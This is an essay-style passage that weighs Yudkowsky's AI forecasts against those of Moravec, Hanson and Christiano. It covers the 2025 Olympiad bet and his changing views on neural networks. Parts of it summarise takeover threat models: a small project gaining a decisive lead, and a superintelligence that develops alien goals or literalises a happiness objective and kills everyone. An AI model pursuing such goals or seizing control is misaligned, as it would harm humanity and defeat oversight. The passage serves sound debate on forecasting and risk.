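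Yudkowsky criticised futurists such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power and then worked out when computers would match it. In 2021 Yudkowsky attacked this approach in an invented dialogue, in which the Moravec character estimates that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and says strong AI should appear around 2010.

Christiano and others objected that Moravec had not predicted this. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach the necessary power before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. The passage is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec again predicted that cheap machines would have the required hardware in the 2020s.

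According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thought Moravec's reasoning committed him to the supercomputer date, but never showed that Moravec had accepted this. One reader of the graph in *Mind Children* thought it left open which of the two machines would bring AGI. The 1998 paper makes Yudkowsky's reading less likely, because Moravec argued that AI improves as researchers get faster hardware, and few researchers have a $10 million machine to themselves.

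The figure of 10^13 is also the lower of the two Yudkowsky settled on in 2001. He concluded that he could build AGI within the decade, while Moravec still predicted it for the 2020s. Christiano thought Moravec's forecast from 1988 had held up better than Yudkowsky's from ten years later.

### Human knowledge, insights and GPT-3

1a3orn found two disagreements too vague to score. One was about how much an AI would need the knowledge people have already accumulated, which Hanson called content. Hanson imagined giving some humans better brains and leaving them in a forest. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of everything it had built up. Yudkowsky thought a mind with the right architecture could do without much of this content.

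In 2017 Google DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level at Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky counted this as strong evidence for his side, because the program played better without centuries of accumulated human knowledge. He summed up his old position as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". Hanson considered it very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much content.

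Hanson's reply seems right, though limited in scope. A Go program can play itself millions of times and get a clear result each time, which isn't possible for most of what people do. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II, where players can't see the whole map, was first trained on human games. Language models learn from a large share of everything humans have written, and 1a3orn noted that more people worked on the data for Google's PaLM 2 model than on its architecture. 1a3orn leaned slightly towards Hanson if language models matter more than AlphaGo Zero for the future of AI, and towards Yudkowsky if they don't. One reader would have given Hanson the point outright.

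Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how many insights separated the AI of the day from human-level AI. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, with perhaps only one or two important ones, while Hanson expected thousands of small improvements. 1a3orn mostly favoured Hanson, citing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A reader replied that the transformer was a very simple idea and that GPT-4 was mainly GPT-3 with far more compute and a lot of engineering. Both descriptions can be true, and neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had said how big an idea must be to count as an insight.

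Yudkowsky made his boldest claim about the debate with Hanson in a 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo. He recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no cortex for designing cars, which suggested that one general architecture could handle many subjects. He said Hanson had not thought that something like GPT-3 should exist. Because GPT-3 was simpler and generalised more widely than Yudkowsky himself had expected, he argued that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", meaning further from Hanson's position than his own had been.

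1a3orn searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. In the closest passage, Yudkowsky says that an AI able to replace a human biologist would have to be able to learn many other jobs too. He compares an AI with only one human-level skill to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers. Yudkowsky is predicting here that a human-level AI would be broad, not that it would be simple. In 2002 he had insisted that intelligence was complex.

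Yudkowsky's memory of Hanson was more accurate. Hanson had called learning from raw data a fantasy, so GPT-3 should have surprised him, probably more than it surprised Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky can fairly claim to have been less wrong than Hanson about generality, but not to have predicted GPT-3.

### Adding up

1a3orn thought that Hanson had done a little better, though readers could get anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson depending on how they weighted the topics. 1a3orn also drew a lesson about method from the fact that Hanson relied on economic ideas that had already been used to make successful predictions, while Yudkowsky based his view of compute on his own account of human evolution, which had no such record.

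Christiano had judged the same debate a year earlier, in the comments on Jotto999's post, and on balance preferred Yudkowsky. His main reason was the question of how soon powerful AI would come, which 1a3orn did not score. Hanson had estimated about 300 years by asking researchers how far their fields had come towards human level in the past 20 years and extrapolating. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, had put progress in reasoning by analogy at 5 per cent. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten of the letter puzzles she used in her research, and it got nine right.

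But Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view of how large an AGI project would be looked bad. The two had been arguing about whether a small group could suddenly overtake the world, and AI projects now cost billions. Habryka replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2, and that small software teams often beat huge ones. Christiano answered that fewer than ten people had built GPT-2, but it was nowhere near taking over the world and later projects kept growing. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against him and said he had already become less confident, though he still expected small groups to stay within a year of the leaders.

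Neither scorer could settle whether FOOM will happen. Early in their book, Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to keep improving its own tools until it can dominate most industries. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something as big as the invention of animal brains. Habryka thought that AI coding tools might soon let a small team get far ahead. Christiano said that if such a tool made a team three times as productive, that was closer to Hanson's picture, especially when the tool's makers were selling it to everyone. Faster research with AI's help is therefore not enough to vindicate Yudkowsky. One project would also have to keep most of the gains to itself, and those gains would have to compound fast enough to put it far ahead of everyone else.

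### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued in 2021 about how abruptly AI would advance, and tried to find something to bet on. Yudkowsky named events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. But Yudkowsky might not be able to win such bets until just before the end of the world. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which the best school-age mathematicians from each country try to solve six very hard problems.

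Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave this an 8 per cent chance. Yudkowsky said at least 16 per cent, and Christiano later treated this as exactly 16.

Yudkowsky won the bet, and Christiano confirmed the result. OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores right after the Olympiad's closing ceremonies in July 2025, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Olympiad coordinators had marked Google's answers by the same criteria as the students' and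 given them 35 points out of 42. The model had worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now give Yudkowsky's view odds of two to one, or a probability of 67 per cent. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 to one, in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky would need seven wins like this in a row, on unrelated questions, to reach odds of 100 to one.

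Even a two-to-one update toward Yudkowsky may be too large. A commenter suggested 1.05 to one, because neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano agreed that readers could reasonably not update much. He also guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 per cent. If so, the result is no reason to trust Yudkowsky over them.

Luck also affected the result. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4 per cent, and both models failed to solve it in 2025.

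Christiano had said beforehand that they would learn little about the nature of intelligence from the bet, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. They disagreed about how soon an AI would win. Google won with a version of its Gemini language model. It trained the model further by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) and gave it good solutions to other problems. A win by a hand-designed seed AI would have settled the bet the same way.

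## What Yudkowsky said about neural networks, then and later

The systems that won gold at the 2025 Olympiad were neural networks, which Yudkowsky had mocked in 2007 and 2008. His readers disagree about whether he thought neural networks would fail or feared what would happen if they succeeded.

### The early texts

In a 2007 blog post, "The Outside the Box Box", Yudkowsky complained about people who try to be original and all come up with the same idea. His example was neural networks, which people outside the field kept proposing as the revolutionary alternative to logic-based programs because they supposedly work like the human brain. By then the idea was about three decades old and had not produced general intelligence.

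He returned to the subject in "Logical or Connectionist AI?" (2008), where "connectionist" is an older word for the neural network approach. He objected to sorting all AI into these two camps. He wrote that neural networks had also been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, though he did not think this alone proved anything. He was equally critical of the old logic-based programs, which he said would not become generally intelligent "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon".

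He did admire one neural network, which controlled a robot and had about twenty neurons. Its builders copied it from a detailed study of biology, gave every neuron its own name and equation, and knew exactly how it worked. But when a commenter using the name Marvin Minsky defended *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of early neural networks, Yudkowsky replied, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts."

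In those other posts he mostly attacked the argument that a network will become intelligent because it resembles a brain. He asked why anyone should compare it to a human brain and not an earthworm's. He thought the usual artificial network resembled a brain about as much as "a voodoo doll resembles its victim". He also thought brains might owe their abilities to the evolution that shaped them, whatever they were made of. He noted that a network with the right kind of units does exactly the same calculation as naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, and guessed that this was one reason such networks often worked well.

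Yudkowsky raised a different objection in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a 2008 book chapter. He wrote that neural networks had grown more powerful over decades of slow tweaking, but their users had no idea how they made decisions and could not easily find out. A "Friendly AI", his term for one that reliably benefits people, would have to rewrite itself repeatedly without changing its goals. He thought the most powerful techniques of the day were basically unsuited to this because their inventors had not been thinking about the problem. In what he called the nightmare scenario, researchers can combine many powerful techniques into a dangerous AI but cannot build a safe one without redoing thirty years of work.

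### Did he expect them to work?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks these texts show that Yudkowsky did not expect neural networks to succeed. In comments on the old posts, Turner collected the quotations and asked readers who was more likely to have written each one, someone who expected them to succeed or someone who didn't. A person who saw the deep learning boom coming is unlikely to have picked neural networks as the standard example of a stale idea.

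Another reader replied that Yudkowsky was making fun of shallow enthusiasts, and that the networks of 2007 were not what produced AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Most of the difficulty, this reader said, had been in finding the right kind of network and buying computers fast enough to train it. Turner answered that everyone, including the enthusiasts, already knew that the existing networks had not produced AGI, so the relevant question was whether Yudkowsky thought further research on them was promising. The other reader eventually agreed that the posts count against Yudkowsky's judgement of what will work, though not necessarily against his judgement of what people can make safe.

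Gwern is more forgiving. He says Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, and objected mainly that nobody could see inside them well enough to trust them with great power. In Gwern's view, Yudkowsky was wrong about timing, as were Gwern himself and nearly everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at the subject. Gwern recalls that neural networks were astonishingly unimpressive in 2008. Even Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of their most enthusiastic promoters, had little more to show than a win in a contest on handwritten digits. Gwern names one exception, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. Legg based this partly on the growth of computing power and partly on discoveries in neuroscience that turned out to matter much less.

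The field had given some grounds for optimism. One reader remembered a 2007 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described a network that squeezed images of handwritten characters through a narrow middle layer and learned to rebuild them. A small ordinary network could then learn to identify the characters from the middle layer. Handwriting was still a modest task, but the first network could learn from far more images because they didn't need labels.

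There were also technical reasons to doubt neural networks. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights in small steps, each of which reduces its errors a little. When networks were small, people assumed that this process would often get stuck on a poor solution. A commenter who had long favoured neural networks said that their own view changed decisively between about 2010 and 2014, when they came to see that the process works very well if a network has more weights than it strictly needs.

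The 2008 chapter is the best evidence for Gwern's reading, because Yudkowsky would have had little reason to fear a catalogue of opaque techniques if he thought they could never produce intelligence. But in the passages Turner collected, he barely mentions safety and mainly complains that nobody could explain why a network should become intelligent. He could easily have believed both that neural networks would be dangerous if they worked and that they were unlikely to work soon.

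Yudkowsky misjudged which method would get there first, as well as the timing. He wanted to build AGI from a design he understood, and the commenter who had favoured neural networks objected that a safer approach is not much use if it never had a chance of working. But nearly everyone made the same mistake, so it is little reason to trust Yudkowsky less than anyone else. It is stronger evidence that he was wrong in 2001 to be so confident that he personally knew how to build AGI.

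One of his defenders thought that part of the old view still held. An automatic training process finds a modern network's abilities without understanding anything, and it needs enormous amounts of data and compute. This fits Yudkowsky's belief that building a mind you don't understand is hard and inefficient. Another commenter warned against defending vague predictions this way, and gave the example of officials who said early in the COVID-19 pandemic that masks did not stop the spread. Someone could defend them by pointing out that cloth masks are poor and many people wear masks badly, but the advice was wrong in its obvious meaning. Similarly, neural networks did turn out to be inefficient, but companies were willing to pay for that, and anyone who had relied on Yudkowsky's posts would have looked for AGI elsewhere.

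### A prediction kept private

The reader who argued with Turner also suggested that we might not learn much from Yudkowsky's silence. If Yudkowsky had foreseen what neural networks could do, he would probably have kept it out of his public writing, because he thought they would be hard to make safe and did not want to encourage anyone.

Yudkowsky does hold things back for this sort of reason. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, he said that if his specifics were correct, it didn't "seem best for Earth" for him to win an argument by giving them.

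Turner replied that Yudkowsky could have published a hash of his prediction. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the string, but if the writer later reveals the text, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that it hasn't changed. Yudkowsky could have claimed credit years later without helping anyone build AI in the meantime. Turner added that if publishing a hash would have raised your opinion of Yudkowsky, his not publishing one should lower it.

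The other reader agreed that this was right for an ideal reasoner, but thought people might reasonably judge predictions differently. They could lower their opinion only of those who made wrong predictions, and not change their opinion of those who made none.

Turner's rule is correct, but you can't tell from it how far your opinion should fall. Suppose one in twenty people who foresaw the success of neural networks would have published a hash, and nobody else would have. The absence of a hash is then 0.95 times as likely if Yudkowsky foresaw that success as if he didn't, so it is hardly evidence. Turner's better argument was that someone with a dangerous secret would not bring up the subject. Yudkowsky brought it up repeatedly, and if he privately expected neural networks to succeed, he was misleading his readers. His later interviews make it very unlikely that he was.

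### What he has admitted

In 2021, while arguing with Christiano, Yudkowsky listed people who had made bold and correct predictions. He credited Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, with predicting that deep learning would work at all, and then that he could conquer Go. He credited Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, with predicting that just adding more layers would keep working long enough to lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky claimed that he himself had recognized early how important AGI would be.

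Gwern thinks Amodei's record is mixed. Amodei was right about scale, but in 2013, by Gwern's account, he seemed to expect that neural networks would have no particular goals and that people could easily confine them to looking things up and answering questions. Another commenter thought this roughly described language models in 2023. Companies have since trained them to act as agents, which makes Amodei's old view look worse.

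Yudkowsky went further in two podcast interviews in 2023. He told Lex Fridman that he used to say that stacking more transformer layers would not get all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 was already past the point where he had expected the method to stop. He said that when this happens, you want to notice it and say "oops". Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, and he said yes. According to one listener, he also said that Gwern had been closer to the truth. Gwern attributes this to following the research literature more closely and keeping a list of cases in which bigger networks did better.

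On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Yudkowsky said that in 2012 he "would not have called" large language models as the way forward. He said they were more "uncannily semi-human" than he could justifiably have predicted from what he knew then. He was also surprised by how long AI was staying in a strange region close to human ability, good at some things and bad at others. He thought he might have foreseen this if he had spent more time thinking about AI with only some abilities, which he had found harder to picture than AI with all of them.

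Yudkowsky made three separate mistakes. In 2012 he did not know which method would succeed. Later, when language models already existed, he underestimated how much they would improve. He also did not expect a long period of uneven, roughly human-level AI. This third mistake matters most for his argument with Hanson, because such a period gives other projects time to catch up with the leader and gives people time to study these systems before anyone builds a much more capable one.

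By the time of his TED talk that year, Yudkowsky thought neural networks might be very close to AGI. His "wild guess" was that something smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers".

### The same conclusion about different machines

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. Clara Collier, who reviewed it in the magazine *Asterisk*, gave Yudkowsky credit for admitting that he had been wrong about neural networks. But Collier complained that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed", even though the AI systems he imagined in 2008 differed from current ones in their architecture, their training and what was needed to improve them. Collier thought the new technology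 might be a reason for hope, because the most capable systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking.

Yudkowsky had already answered a similar argument from Patel. He compared a language model to an actor, who does not turn into the character. Developers train the model to predict what anybody on the internet will write next, so it has to switch quickly from one kind of person to another, which no human has ever had to do. He expected the system doing the predicting to be quite alien and to develop strange aims of its own as it got smarter. Patel suggested that a system that actually was the person would be simpler than one pretending to be, and that training would favour the simpler one. Yudkowsky replied that nobody was training the model to be any one person. He agreed that learning from human text made a good outcome more likely, maybe ten times more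 likely, but said this helped little when the chance was nearly zero to begin with.

Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied to the criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sabien acknowledged that some of Yudkowsky's guesses about the technology were wrong, but said the choice of technology was never central to his case. Yudkowsky had always argued that it would be very hard to give a sufficiently powerful AI the right goals, even if its builders fully understood how it worked. Sabien saw even less reason for hope now that developers grow their systems instead of crafting them, and understand them much less. He compared the situation to playing against the chess program Stockfish, because you can be confident that it will win even though you can't predict its moves.

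One critic objected that Sabien was defending a weaker claim than the book makes. The critic accepted that making AI safe may well be hard, but said an unsafe AI might strike a deal with people, or might have no goals of its own and act like a tool. To rule out such possibilities, MIRI would need to argue from how real systems work, which would make its past predictions about those systems relevant.

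Sabien is right that an argument about goals can still hold if a guess about technology was wrong. Yudkowsky had also described the worry about opaque systems in the 2008 chapter, so he did not invent it after the fact. But the critic is right that near-certainty needs more support than this. People trust Stockfish because it has beaten human players in many games, and nobody has a record like that for superintelligence.

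An older dispute shows how hard it is to test the argument against the new technology. The scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that an AI could learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and work to increase it. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence with this goal might fill the world with tiny smiling faces. Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, later observed that neural networks easily learn what human faces look like, complex as they are, and suggested that they might learn human values just as well. Some readers concluded that Yudkowsky's prediction had failed. Others pointed out that he had explicitly allowed for "a very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face", and that an AI can know what people value without wanting it. Grace's example weakens the idea that human values are too complicated for a machine to learn, but it leaves open whether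 developers can make a machine act on them.

### When he changed his mind

The forum member who had quoted Collier to Sabien also complained that Yudkowsky had never explained when or why he changed his mind about neural networks. They remembered him writing in a Facebook group, in about 2015 or 2016, that deep learning was not "the royal road" to AGI and that symbolic AI, the logic-based kind, was more likely to lead to it. Someone had told almost the same story on LessWrong in 2023, with the same Facebook group, phrase and contrast with the TED talk. Both accounts almost certainly come from one person, so they should not count as two witnesses.

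Another commenter pointed out that the story did not fit what Yudkowsky had written in 2008 about logic-based programs and computers the size of the moon. After finding the old Facebook comments in January 2026, the forum member realized they had misremembered important details and warned readers, in a note added to their posts, to treat the recollection as unreliable.

There is also a story that AlphaGo changed his mind in 2016. It comes from a commenter who heard a former MIRI employee say that Yudkowsky had been surprised while watching the match. A second commenter vaguely remembered him writing about it at the time. This is plausible, and he later treated Hassabis's prediction about Go as bold, but he could have been surprised by a Go program without deciding that neural networks would lead to AGI.

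His own interviews are much better evidence than these stories. He was speaking on the record and admitting something that hurt his reputation as a forecaster, so there is little reason to doubt that language models surprised him. By admitting it, he also partly answered Garfinkel's complaint, made the year before, that he did not own up to his mistakes. But we can't learn from the interviews how likely he thought it was in 2008 that neural networks would succeed, because he gave no probability then and nobody can reliably recall one fifteen years later. He had already misremembered what he said to Hanson. The surprise did not make him less worried, and he told Patel in the same interview, "I think we are all going to die."
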